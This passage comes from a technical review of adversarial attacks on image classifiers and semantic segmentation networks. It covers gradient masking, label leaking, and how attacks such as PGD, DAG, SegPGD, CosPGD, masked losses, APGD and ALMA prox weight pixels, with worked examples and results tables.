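Arnab and colleagues attribute the masking to the size of the gradient, arguing that confident predictions have a small loss, which makes attacks that follow its gradient less effective. This can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM and the iterative attack use only the gradient's signs. If every entry shrinks by a factor of a thousand, the perturbation stays the same. High confidence can weaken these attacks only if parts of the gradient become small enough to round to zero, or if it changes how much each output pixel contributes to the gradient relative to the others.

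Rounding happens in practice. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer stores a probability as exactly 1 if it is within about 0.00000003 of 1. For a pixel with two classes, this happens at a margin of about 17, and the correct class's weight in the gradient, $p_i - 1$, becomes zero. The wrong class's weight stays above zero up to a margin of almost 90, because floating-point numbers can represent much smaller differences near 0 than near 1.

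*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients of this kind in voting-data classifiers, whose two outputs were often exactly 1 and 0. The paper attributes the zero gradients to floating-point arithmetic and overcomes them with a different loss.

Rounding alone is unlikely to have erased CRF-RNN's gradient. Its mean confidence of 99.1% is 0.9% short of certainty, which is far too much to round to zero, so some pixels must still contribute. Many others may contribute nothing. If every pixel had two plausible classes, and the network were either certain of a pixel's label or gave it a probability of 84%, then FCN8s would match both of its averages with 30% of its pixels uncertain, compared with only 5.6% for CRF-RNN. Real probabilities are surely more varied, but CRF-RNN's first gradient probably depends on far fewer of the correctly labelled pixels than FCN8s's does.

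The balance between pixels can change even without rounding. For example, three pixels with two classes each might have margins of −2, 1 and 4, so the first pixel is already wrong. If an extra layer triples every margin, each pixel's share of the total weight in the loss gradient changes, but no label changes on any image.

| Margins | Wrong pixel | Barely correct pixel | Confident pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
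| −2, 1, 4 | 75.4% | 23.0% | 1.5% |
| −6, 3, 12 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.0006% |

Together, the two pixels that the attacker still has to flip fall from about a quarter of the weight to less than a twentieth. If the output were a single two-class pixel, tripling the margin would not change FGSM's perturbation, except through rounding. Confidence can therefore mislead a sign-based attack on a structured output in a way that is impossible for a single two-class output. With more than two classes, confidence also changes how much weight each wrong class gets.

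The same arithmetic explains why targeted attacks work. They are designed to raise the probability of the least likely class, which is close to zero at every confident pixel. The gradient therefore has a weight of about −1 on the target class and +1 on the predicted class, however confident the prediction is. These weights are too large to round to zero, and all confident pixels count about equally. Since the gradient still passes through the CRF layer, the problem comes from combining very confident predictions with the untargeted loss, not from the layer itself.

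Arnab and colleagues' experiments don't show whether rounding or imbalance matters more, because a targeted loss fixes both. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) finds that attacking correct pixels with a confidence of 1 has almost no effect, but this doesn't settle the question either, because such pixels may have no usable gradient or may be too hard to flip. Repeating the FGSM attack on CRF-RNN with 64-bit numbers would help tell the two apart. If the attack became much stronger, rounding would be the cause, and if it hardly changed, imbalance would be the better explanation.

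Iteration alone didn't overcome this masking, since CRF-RNN kept its advantage under the untargeted iterative attack. Under FGSM, the average probability of the predicted label stayed above 90% for every version of the network and every perturbation budget. If pixels stay this confident during an iterative attack too, each new gradient has much the same imbalance as the last. To get around the masking, the attacker needed to change the loss or the source model.

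### Classifiers that learned to weaken the attack

Training a classifier on single-step attacks can cause a different kind of masking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with one step towards the least likely class. At a budget of 8, the trained network was 74.5% accurate under this attack and 77.6% accurate on clean images. Ten small steps towards the least likely class reduced its accuracy to 3.0%, only slightly above the 1.8% of a network with ordinary training.

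*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how training on attacked images can produce a misleading gradient. Training lowers the loss on these images, but the network's weights also determine what the images look like. The network can therefore reach a low loss either by becoming robust to every perturbation within the budget or by bending the loss around each image so that the first gradient leads to a harmless perturbation. Training does not favor real robustness, because both outcomes lower the loss.

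The Inception v3 that Kurakin's group adversarially trained shows the second outcome. The loss after one step was on average 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on a standard Inception v3. The cosine similarity between single-step and iterative perturbations was also lower, at 0.02 compared with 0.13. The single step was weak because the gradient pointed in a poor direction, not because it had vanished, since its average size was larger on the adversarially trained network (0.17 compared with 0.10).

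The gradient turned out to point in a poor direction only near the original image. Tramèr and colleagues first moved every input value up or down at random by half the budget, then used the other half for a single gradient step. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that each network misclassified with a total budget of 16/256. The transferred attack is the strongest single-step attack from any of the other models they tested.

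| Network | Clean | One step | One step, transferred | Random start, one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step attacks | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on one-step attacks | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

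Both adversarially trained networks show the second warning sign, because a perturbation transferred from another network fools them more often than one computed on the network itself. The opposite is true of the standard networks. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random start followed by one gradient step works better than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the clean image gave a worse first step than random noise. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps work better.

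Perturbations from the adversarially trained networks were also weaker against other networks. Those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled the standard Inception v3 on 36.4% of images, compared with 43.8% for perturbations from Inception v4. Besides teaching the network to recognise a particular attack, the training had made the network's gradient a poor source of attacks on any network.

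This masking needs a different remedy from CRF-RNN's. The single-step attack here is already targeted, so aiming for the least likely class doesn't help, but taking more steps does. The attack finds better gradients once it moves away from the clean image, whereas the gradients of a confident CRF-RNN can remain misleading even further from that image.

Standard segmentation models and standard classifiers never saw attacked images in training, so they have not learned to weaken attacks. Even so, the random start raises the error of the standard Inception v3 by 10.4 points. Part of this increase may come from the shorter gradient step, but when Kurakin and colleagues halved the budget of a single-step attack from 16 to 8, a standard Inception v3's error rose by only 2.3 points. The first gradient therefore seems somewhat unreliable even on ordinary classifiers. The same comparison on a segmentation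 model would need only one gradient per image and would show how much of FGSM's weakness comes from an unreliable first gradient.

A random start is less dependable when used in training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start prevents masking in classifiers trained on one-step attacks. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on single-step attacks with random starts, its accuracy was over 90% against that attack and 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Masking can also develop during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports FGSM and PGD losses diverging late in training, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured. This change is related to what later work calls catastrophic overfitting.

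### Attacks that give away the answer

Attacking a model with FGSM can raise its accuracy if the model was trained on FGSM images, an effect Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. They trained an Inception v3 this way and measured 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked with FGSM at a budget of 8.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In two-class logistic regression, FGSM adds $-\epsilon\, y \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the image. This pattern is the same for every image except for its sign, which depends only on $y$. A more flexible network trained on such images could learn to infer the label from the pattern.

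Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label, and when it was iterative, presumably because iterative perturbations are less predictable. They therefore advise testers who use a single-step attack to replace the correct label with the model's own prediction. The effect varies a lot in size. A handwritten-digit classifier they re-examined leaked only 79 of 10,000 labels, too few to hide the damage from the attack.

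Reading the label may not be the only cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images even when the attacker didn't use the correct labels. It also finds a slightly negative correlation between gradients at clean and attacked images for budgets between about 1 and 3. At those budgets, a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it, even if the attack doesn't use the correct label.

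### Does a larger budget rule out masking?

Attacks can also stall on models with useful gradients. In early experiments, Croce and colleagues noticed that their attacks on segmentation models sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. Accuracy eventually fell to zero when they increased the budget, so they concluded that the gradients were valid and that the problem was optimisation, not masking.

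Their main results fit this account, but they only cover perturbations up to 12/255, where accuracy is still above zero. The table shows the pixel accuracy of three adversarially trained models under the strongest of three attacks, each run for 300 steps. ADE20K is a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, and UPerNet and Segmenter are segmentation networks.

| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
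|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 70.5% | 55.5% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 69.1% | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

If accuracy had levelled off well above zero, the attack would certainly have been failing, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image. A fall to zero is weaker evidence that the attack works, because very large perturbations can destroy the output just by acting as noise, as FGSM's probably did on Cityscapes.

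Noise doesn't seem to explain the results at 12/255. At that budget, CosPGD left the VOC model with 56.6% accuracy, while one of the attacks by Croce and colleagues left it with 31.5% after the same number of steps. If only the size of the perturbation mattered, the choice of loss shouldn't make so much difference. The gradients must carry useful information that some losses use better than others.

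Success at a large budget doesn't show that the attack finds the errors within a smaller one. Suppose a pixel's margin depends on one input change $d$:

$$m(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - d/2 & \text{if } d \ge -0.5, \\ 3.25 + 4d & \text{if } d < -0.5. \end{cases}$$

At $d = 0$, the gradient points toward increasing $d$. With a budget of 3, following it succeeds because the margin is −0.5 at $d = 3$. With a budget of 1, the attack stops at $d = 1$ with a margin of 0.5, and the pixel looks robust. But moving to $d = -1$ would have given a margin of −0.75. The model passes the larger-budget test even though the attack misses an error at the budget that matters.

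Croce and colleagues saw something similar on their own models. With the same number of steps, an attack that started with twice the budget and gradually reduced it usually found more errors than one that kept the final budget throughout. Their larger-budget test was therefore consistent with an attack overestimating robustness at the smaller budget.

Nor does the test show that the first gradient is reliable. The Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step attacks would pass it under an iterative attack, as its accuracy falls steadily with the budget:

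| Budget ε | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The single-step attack gains nothing from a budget eight times as large, which is the fourth warning sign. But this sign isn't reliable for single-step attacks either. Under a single-step attack, a standard Inception v3 had an accuracy of 27.2% at a budget of 8 and 29.5% at 16, most likely because the longer step went too far. The larger-budget test is therefore more informative with an iterative attack, where it shows whether gradients become useful somewhere along the attack's path.

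Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks all use the model's gradients and may therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that rely on gradient masking. They leave gradient-free attacks to future work and argue that masking is rarely a problem for adversarially trained models. Athalye and colleagues similarly found no warning signs of masking in classifiers trained with PGD.

In transfer tests by Gu's group, one adversarially trained DeepLabv3 did slightly worse under a transferred attack than under a white-box one. This small reason for caution doesn't prove gradient masking, but it does show that even a 100-step white-box attack can miss errors that a transferred attack finds.

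## How do iterative attacks overcome these obstacles?

An iterative attack computes a new gradient after every small step, so it can respond to the effects of earlier steps. As pixels lose margin, their weights in the gradient change, and so does the direction of the attack. When the network responds nonlinearly to the perturbation, the next gradient reflects the new local slope. Because each step uses only part of the perturbation budget, a later step can reverse an earlier one that moved the input in a bad direction.

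The single pixel used earlier to illustrate curvature, with the margin $m(d) = 0.3 - d + 3\max(0,\, d - 0.5)$, is a simple example. FGSM jumps to $d = 1$, where the margin is 0.8 and the pixel is still classified correctly. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches $d = 0.5$ after two steps, where the margin is −0.2 and the pixel is misclassified. The third step overshoots to $d = 0.75$, where the margin is 0.3, but the gradient there has the opposite sign, so the fourth step returns to $d = 0.5$. The attack keeps alternating between these two points, which is why attackers often keep the best image found so far or gradually shorten the steps.

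Recomputing the gradient at each step doesn't always solve the problem. In case B of the two-pixel example, PGD stayed in the corner where FGSM had stopped, because the pixel that was already wrong dominated every later gradient. Real PGD attacks can also be improved, mostly on adversarially trained models, since ten steps already make most of a standard model's output wrong. Most attacks designed for segmentation keep PGD's small steps and change how much each pixel counts.

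### DAG: attack only what is still right

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which drops each output element from the attack as soon as the model gets it wrong. The attacker first pairs every class with a random wrong class, so that element $n$ with the correct label $l_n$ also has a wrong label $l'_n$. At step $m$, let $\mathcal{T}_m$ be the set of elements that the model still classifies correctly. The attacker computes

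$$r_m = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{T}_m} \big( \nabla_x f_{l'_n} - \nabla_x f_{l_n} \big), \qquad r'_m = \frac{0.5}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m,$$

where $f$ stands for an element's scores before the softmax, and adds $r'_m$ to the image. Because the formula uses raw scores, a confident pixel counts as much as a doubtful one. The second formula rescales the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Unlike a sign step, this hardly moves the input values with small gradients.

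The attack stops when no elements are still classified correctly, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection. It took an average of 31.78 steps against an FCN segmentation network built on the early image classifier AlexNet, and 54.02 against one built on VGG. Xie and colleagues write that fewer than 1% of images reached the limit. The released code has a looser stopping rule than the paper and stops once 99% of the pixels are wrong, according to *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022).

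DAG lowered the VGG network's mIoU on VOC from 65.49 to 4.09. Most of the remainder may come from the background, which Xie and colleagues didn't attack. With 21 classes, an intact background can contribute at most 4.8 points. When they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, the mIoU was 65.47, so DAG's perturbations work because of their pattern and not as noise. Noise probably caused much of FGSM's effect at a budget of 32.

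Object detectors present an extra difficulty. Faster R-CNN, the detector in these experiments, first proposes boxes that may contain objects and then classifies each one. Even if the attacker makes the model misclassify the boxes proposed for the clean image, the perturbed image may produce new boxes that the model classifies correctly.

Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking many more boxes. A detector normally discards a proposal that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. Raising the permitted overlap from an IoU of 0.70 to 0.90 increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. They then kept the proposals that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and scored above 0.1 for that object's class. Most places where the detector might find an object were then only a few pixels from an attacked box, so errors carried over to the new proposals.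 The VGG detector's mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detection, fell from 69.14 to 5.92.

Attacks on the two detectors took 47.05 and 41.42 steps on average, both between the averages for the two segmentation networks. These counts don't clearly support the argument by Xie's group that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks because they have far more possible outputs.

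DAG has no perturbation budget or other mechanism to keep the perturbation small. It adds steps until enough elements are wrong, so it doesn't directly measure how much damage is possible within a budget of 8/255.

### SegPGD: bring the wrong pixels back gradually

SegPGD, by Gu and colleagues, works within a fixed budget and keeps misclassified pixels in the loss at a reduced weight. At step $t$ of $T$, the attacker multiplies the loss of correctly classified pixels by $1-\lambda$ and that of misclassified pixels by $\lambda$, where $\lambda(t) = (t-1)/2T$, and then takes an ordinary PGD step on the result. SegFGSM, the single-step version, uses the same weighting. In a ten-step attack, the weight on misclassified pixels is 0 in the first step, 0.25 in the sixth and 0.45 in the last, when the weight on correctly classified pixels is 0.55.

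Setting $\lambda$ to 0 throughout would be simpler, and would make the attack resemble DAG. But a pixel outside the loss has nothing to keep it wrong. Suppose that one input change $d$ between −1 and 1 affects two pixels with the margins

$$m_1 = 0.5 - d, \qquad m_2 = 4 + d.$$

Only pixel 1 can become wrong within the budget. With steps of 0.25, both attacks reach $d = 0.75$ after three steps, where pixel 1 is wrong. The attack with $\lambda = 0$ then has only pixel 2 in its loss, and that pixel's gradient points the other way. Its fourth step returns to $d = 0.5$, where pixel 1 is right again if a margin of zero counts as correct. The attack keeps alternating between these two values of $d$, and after ten steps both pixels are right.

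SegPGD avoids this even with a small weight on pixel 1. At the fourth of ten steps, $\lambda$ is 0.15 and pixel 1 pulls with a strength of 0.084. Pixel 2 pulls with a strength of only 0.007 because its prediction is so confident. The attack moves on to $d = 1$ and stays there, with pixel 1 misclassified.

Gu's group also found that a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 doesn't reliably help. Late in the attack, when most pixels are misclassified, a low weight on those pixels lets some of them be classified correctly again. The group tested logarithmic and exponential schedules for raising $\lambda$, which reach about 0.29 and 0.21 halfway through the attack, compared with 0.25 for the linear schedule. All three schedules worked about equally well.

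The schedule for $\lambda$ depends on the planned number of steps, $T$, so planning fewer steps can change the attack's path. In Case B, where the margins were $m_1 = 1 - d_1 - 3d_2$ and $m_2 = 4 + 2d_1 - 4d_2$, a ten-step SegPGD attack with steps of 0.25 makes the model misclassify both pixels by the fifth step. If the attacker plans only five steps, $\lambda$ rises twice as fast, pixel 1 continues to dominate the gradient, and the attack ends in the same corner as plain PGD.

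The "Convergence Analysis" section of the SegPGD paper contains no proof of convergence, which would need assumptions about the loss and the step size, and a statement about where the attack ends up or how quickly. The paper argues that SegPGD's first step causes more pixels to be misclassified than PGD's because it uses only the gradients of correctly classified pixels, and pixels that start out wrong rarely recover. For later steps, it argues that giving correct pixels a higher weight has a similar effect. The argument for the first step is also incomplete. Following the gradient of the correct pixels' loss initially raises that loss as fast as possible, but as the paper points out, a higher loss needn't mean more errors.

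The evidence for SegPGD is therefore experimental. The paper's curves show that SegPGD produces more wrong pixels than PGD after the same number of steps. With 100 steps on VOC, SegPGD lowered the mIoU of the PSPNet trained with three-step PGD to 9.67, while PGD lowered it to 13.89. The difference was much smaller for the PSPNet trained with seven-step PGD, where SegPGD lowered the mIoU to 16.20 and PGD to 16.97.

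### CosPGD: replace the switch with a dial

Under SegPGD, a pixel's weight jumps whenever its label changes. Agnihotri and colleagues made the change gradual in CosPGD, by multiplying each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the correct label. For segmentation, this factor is

$$c_i = \frac{p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_{ik}^2}},$$

where $p_i$ is again the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the factor is nearly 1 at $p_i = 0.99$, 0.71 at $p_i = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p_i = 0.01$. Agnihotri's group proves that the factor can change by at most a constant times the change in the pixel's scores, so a small step can't suddenly rearrange the weights.

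Multiplying the loss has a side effect if the attacker differentiates the whole product, as in the paper's formula. With two classes, the product $-c_i \log p_i$ is largest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.41. If a pixel's probability is below that, the attack raises it again. The pixel stays misclassified but close to the decision boundary, where a later step could easily flip it back. If the attacker instead treats $c_i$ as a fixed weight, a badly misclassified pixel only loses influence.

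The cosine also works for tasks such as optical flow, where predictions aren't simply right or wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues apply the softmax to both the predicted and the correct values before comparing them. In a targeted attack, they weight each point by $1 - c_i$, so points whose predictions are far from the target count more.

However, the softmax can hide errors because it depends only on the differences between values. A predicted motion of (10, 10) and a target of (0, 0) both become (0.5, 0.5), so their similarity is 1. A targeted attack would then give this point a weight of zero, even though the prediction is far from the target.

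Researchers disagree about how well CosPGD performs on segmentation. Agnihotri's group reports that it beats SegPGD by a significant margin. But when Croce and colleagues ran both attacks for 300 steps on six models, with three budgets each, CosPGD was weaker in all 18 tests, leaving pixel accuracy higher than SegPGD did.

The number of steps may explain part of the disagreement, since Agnihotri and colleagues designed CosPGD to work with few. Differences in implementation may matter more. Croce's group wrote its own versions of both attacks, based partly on correspondence with Agnihotri's group. Its formula for CosPGD replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1.

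Using the sigmoid instead of the softmax could nearly cancel the weighting. For a pixel with a score of 10 for the correct class and 3 for each of two wrong ones, the softmax gives a factor of almost exactly 1, which falls to about 0.001 if the correct class and one wrong class swap scores. With the sigmoid, the same swap only lowers the factor from 0.60 to 0.57. If the code follows the published formula, the 18 tests may provide little evidence about the softmax version.

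### Losses that lose interest in wrong pixels

Croce and colleagues looked for a loss that does the weighting by itself. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ and, unlike cross-entropy, has an upper limit. They apply it to a pixel's predicted probabilities and a distribution that puts all probability on the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the score $u_{ik}$ simplifies to

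$$\frac{\partial L_{JS}}{\partial u_{ik}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\, p_i \log\frac{1+p_i}{p_i}}_{\text{new factor}} \cdot \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial u_{ik}}.$$

The new loss therefore pushes each pixel's scores in the same direction as cross-entropy and changes only how much the pixel counts. The factor is about 0.35 for a confident correct pixel and goes to zero as $p_i$ does, so badly misclassified pixels have almost no effect on the attack, even without a mask. This helps an attacker who has thousands of other pixels to flip, but it would be a serious flaw in a targeted or defensive use of the loss on a classifier, because a very wrong prediction would produce almost no gradient.

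Jensen–Shannon only partly corrects this imbalance. With two classes, a wrong pixel at $p_i = 0.01$ has 99 times the weight of a correct pixel at 0.99 under cross-entropy, and still has 6.6 times the weight under Jensen–Shannon. The two pixels have equal weight only when the wrong pixel's probability has fallen to about 0.001.

The second loss is masked cross-entropy, which is ordinary cross-entropy for correct pixels and zero for wrong ones. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it carries the risk Gu's group described, of pixels flipping back and forth between correct and wrong. They suggest that the mask works best at large budgets, where wrong pixels are so far past the decision boundary that they rarely cross back. At small budgets, many pixels are close to the boundary on either side, so a smoother loss should do better.

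The third loss is aimed at mIoU, which an attacker can't minimise directly one image at a time. Croce's group gets around this with an upper bound. Removing the false positives from the denominator of a class's IoU can only make the fraction larger, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s}, \qquad N_s = TP_s + FN_s.$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of pixels of class $s$, so $TP_s/N_s$ is the accuracy on that class. Averaging over the $K$ classes, and splitting the correct pixels by image, gives

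$$\mathrm{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s} \frac{TP_s}{N_s} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\text{images } j}\; \sum_{s} \frac{TP_{sj}}{N_s}.$$

The balanced masked loss divides each correctly classified pixel's cross-entropy by $N_s$, the number of pixels of its class $s$, so pixels of rare classes count more. $N_s$ is counted on the training images so that the attack uses nothing from the test set. Each image now has its own term, which the attacker can reduce separately.

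Class-averaged accuracy is an upper bound on mIoU, so a low value guarantees a low mIoU, but it can rank two attacks wrongly. In the invented street scene with 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, attack A erased the pedestrians and attack B turned 50 road pixels into pedestrian. Class-averaged accuracy is 48.9% under A and 61.1% under B, so A looks stronger. But mIoU is 44.0% under A and only 27.1% under B, because B's false pedestrian pixels lower the pedestrian IoU without lowering the pedestrian accuracy.

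The table compares the losses on two UPerNet models for VOC. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU, both in percent.

| Loss | Standard, 0.5/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 8/255 | Adversarially trained, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 46.9 / 24.0 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 43.0 / 18.6 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
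| Jensen–Shannon | 36.7 / 16.3 | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Masked | 33.2 / 13.0 | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Masked, balanced | 37.9 / 10.1 | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |

The choice of loss hardly matters at a budget of 4/255 but matters a great deal at 12/255. On the adversarially trained model, the masked loss ranks fourth at reducing pixel accuracy at the smallest budget and first at the largest, as Croce and colleagues expected. Among the five single attacks, it gave the lowest pixel accuracy in 11 of the 18 tests, and the balanced version gave the lowest mIoU in 15. Because no loss is best in every test, Croce and colleagues run all three in a combined test called SEA.

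These numbers don't isolate the effect of the loss, because Croce's group ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD steps but used a better search method for its own losses. This difference may also explain why a mask that worked badly for Gu's group works well here.

### A better search for the same loss

That search method builds on Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size based on the progress of the loss. APGD begins with large steps. When the loss stops improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. The smaller steps can stop an attack from swinging back and forth across a boundary.

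A mask interferes with this because a pixel leaves the masked loss once it is misclassified. The total then drops, which can make a successful step look like a failure. Croce and colleagues therefore use the mask only to compute the gradient.

They also let the attack start with a budget that is too large, because their early attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended one. With 300 steps, the attack proceeds as follows:

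1. It takes 90 steps with a budget of 2ε.
2. It clips the result to 1.5ε and takes another 90 steps.
3. It clips the result to ε and takes the last 120 steps.

Case B shows how this can help. With a budget of 1, plain PGD stays at $(1, 1)$, where pixel 2 is right. With a budget of 2 and steps of 0.25, it continues to $(2, 2)$, where pixel 2's margin has fallen to zero. Pixel 2 now slightly outweighs pixel 1, and the attack lowers $d_1$ to −2. Clipping to 1.5 and then to 1 leads to $(-1, 1)$, where both pixels are wrong. The larger box let the attack go around the low-loss region between the two corners. Starting with a larger budget and shrinking it doesn't change the loss or the pixel weights, so it can be combined with any of the losses above.

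Croce's group compared shrinking the budget with two standard attacks that used the same amount of computation on the adversarially trained UPerNet. One standard attack was a single run of 300 steps at the final budget, and the other was three runs of 100 steps from different random starts. Shrinking the budget gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case, and its advantage was largest at 12/255. Because all three methods used the same losses, this comparison is better evidence for the search method than the table above is for the losses.

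### Finding the smallest perturbation that works

Rony and colleagues' attack, ALMA prox, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify at least 99% of the pixels, rather than fixing the perturbation budget and counting errors. Each pixel becomes a constraint, and a full-size Cityscapes image has more than two million pixels.

The constraint uses a rescaled margin. It divides the difference between the correct score and the best wrong score by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores:

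$$c_i = \frac{u_{i y_i} - \max_{k \ne y_i} u_{ik}}{u_{i(1)} - u_{i(3)}}.$$

The pixel is wrong when $c_i$ is negative. Dividing all of a pixel's scores by ten changes neither its label nor $c_i$, so the attack isn't misled by differences in scale, which defeated equal weighting in the two-pixel example. The attack then minimises

$$\|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_i P(w\,c_i,\, \rho_i,\, \mu_i),$$

where $P$ is a penalty that grows as $c_i$ rises above zero. Every pixel has its own multiplier $\mu_i$, which goes up while the pixel remains right and down once it is wrong. The attack thus learns over hundreds of steps how much weight each pixel needs, information that a single gradient can't provide. The numbers $\rho_i$ control how steep the penalty is, and a common factor $w$ rises when fewer than 99% of the pixels are wrong and falls otherwise.

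ALMA prox also drops pixels, but unlike DAG, it drops the hardest ones. It removes them gradually, up to 1% of the total, because their multipliers would otherwise keep growing and force a larger perturbation on the whole image.

The first term of the objective, the largest change to any input value, is awkward for gradient descent because its gradient usually affects only one value at a time. The attack handles it separately after each gradient step, with a so-called proximal step. It looks for a ceiling $\beta$ and clips all changes to between −β and β, choosing β to minimise

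$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (\delta^{\text{clipped}}_j - \delta_j)^2 + \lambda \beta,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the step size. A lower ceiling makes the perturbation smaller but moves it further from the gradient step's result. A simple interval search finds the best ceiling in at most 29 rounds.

The next table gives the median perturbation size for two DeepLabv3+ networks, on the 0 to 255 scale. The PGD attacks searched for the smallest successful budget in 13 rounds of 40 steps, or 520 steps in total, while ALMA prox took 500 steps. The targeted attack on Cityscapes aims for a typical street layout. "Fails" means the attack didn't reach 99% on at least half of the images.

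| Attack | VOC, untargeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | Fails | 3.49 |
| PGD, rescaled margin | 7.22 | 17.75 | 8.37 |
| DAG | 5.69 | 6.30 | 11.34 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

The two PGD rows support the idea that pixel weights matter. In the untargeted attack on Cityscapes, PGD fails with cross-entropy but succeeds with the rescaled margin, with the same network, task and number of steps. Cross-entropy does better in the targeted attack, where a pixel that has reached its target has almost no loss left, so the remaining pixels get most of the weight. The targeted task is also easier in one respect, because many pixels of a street scene already have the target label.

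DAG's perturbations are about 20 times as large as ALMA prox's in the untargeted tests. DAG has no step that shrinks a perturbation, so this difference doesn't show that it weights the pixels badly. DAG is also much faster, taking 19.5 seconds per Cityscapes image on this network, compared with 161.9 for ALMA prox.

Perturbations of 0.24 or 0.32 would be lost if the image were saved as an ordinary image file, which stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding would remove any change smaller than 0.5 and restore the original image. Rony and colleagues note that their attack doesn't produce valid 8-bit images. The results still show how close the models are to failure.

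ALMA prox is less dependable on models that resist small perturbations. Croce and colleagues compared it with APGD on the masked loss, using 160 VOC images and counting an image as robust if the attack didn't cause 99% of its pixels to be misclassified. The attacks performed similarly on a standard UPerNet. On an adversarially trained UPerNet, with a perturbation size of 32/255, 77% of the images were robust to ALMA prox and none were robust to APGD, even though ALMA prox used 500 steps and APGD used 300. Croce and colleagues ran ALMA prox with its default settings, so other settings might reduce the difference.

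### EroSeg: from doubtful pixels to confident ones

EroSeg, from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, also chooses which correct pixels to attack, and it begins with the least confident. Its initial set contains the correct pixels with a confidence below 0.8. The threshold then rises with each step:

$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\, e^{-0.8t}.$$

The paper also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3, because attacking only the objects did more damage than attacking all pixels equally. The idea is that errors start at vulnerable pixels, often near the edges of objects, and spread to more stable neighbours. Segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings to predict its label, so misclassified neighbours should make a confidently classified pixel easier to flip.

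EroSeg's formula only raises a confidence threshold and doesn't take neighbouring pixels into account. The threshold rises quickly, from 0.91 at the first step to 0.992 at the fourth, and by the tenth step the attack leaves out only pixels with a confidence above 0.9999. From then on, EroSeg is practically masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects. A comparison with that loss would show whether the gradual start matters, but the paper compares EroSeg only with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD.

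EroSeg did better than all four on standard VOC models in runs of 3 to 50 steps. After ten steps, it had reduced mIoU to below 3%, compared with about 8% for PGD. This is a useful gain for short attacks, though both methods make most of the segmentation wrong.

### How the weights compare

The table compares how much weight each of these attacks gives to four typical pixels, relative to a barely correct pixel. It assumes two classes, treats CosPGD's factor as fixed, and leaves out EroSeg's extra weight on objects.

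| Attack | Confidently right (p = 0.99) | Barely right (p = 0.6) | Barely wrong (p = 0.4) | Badly wrong (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.025 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DAG | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
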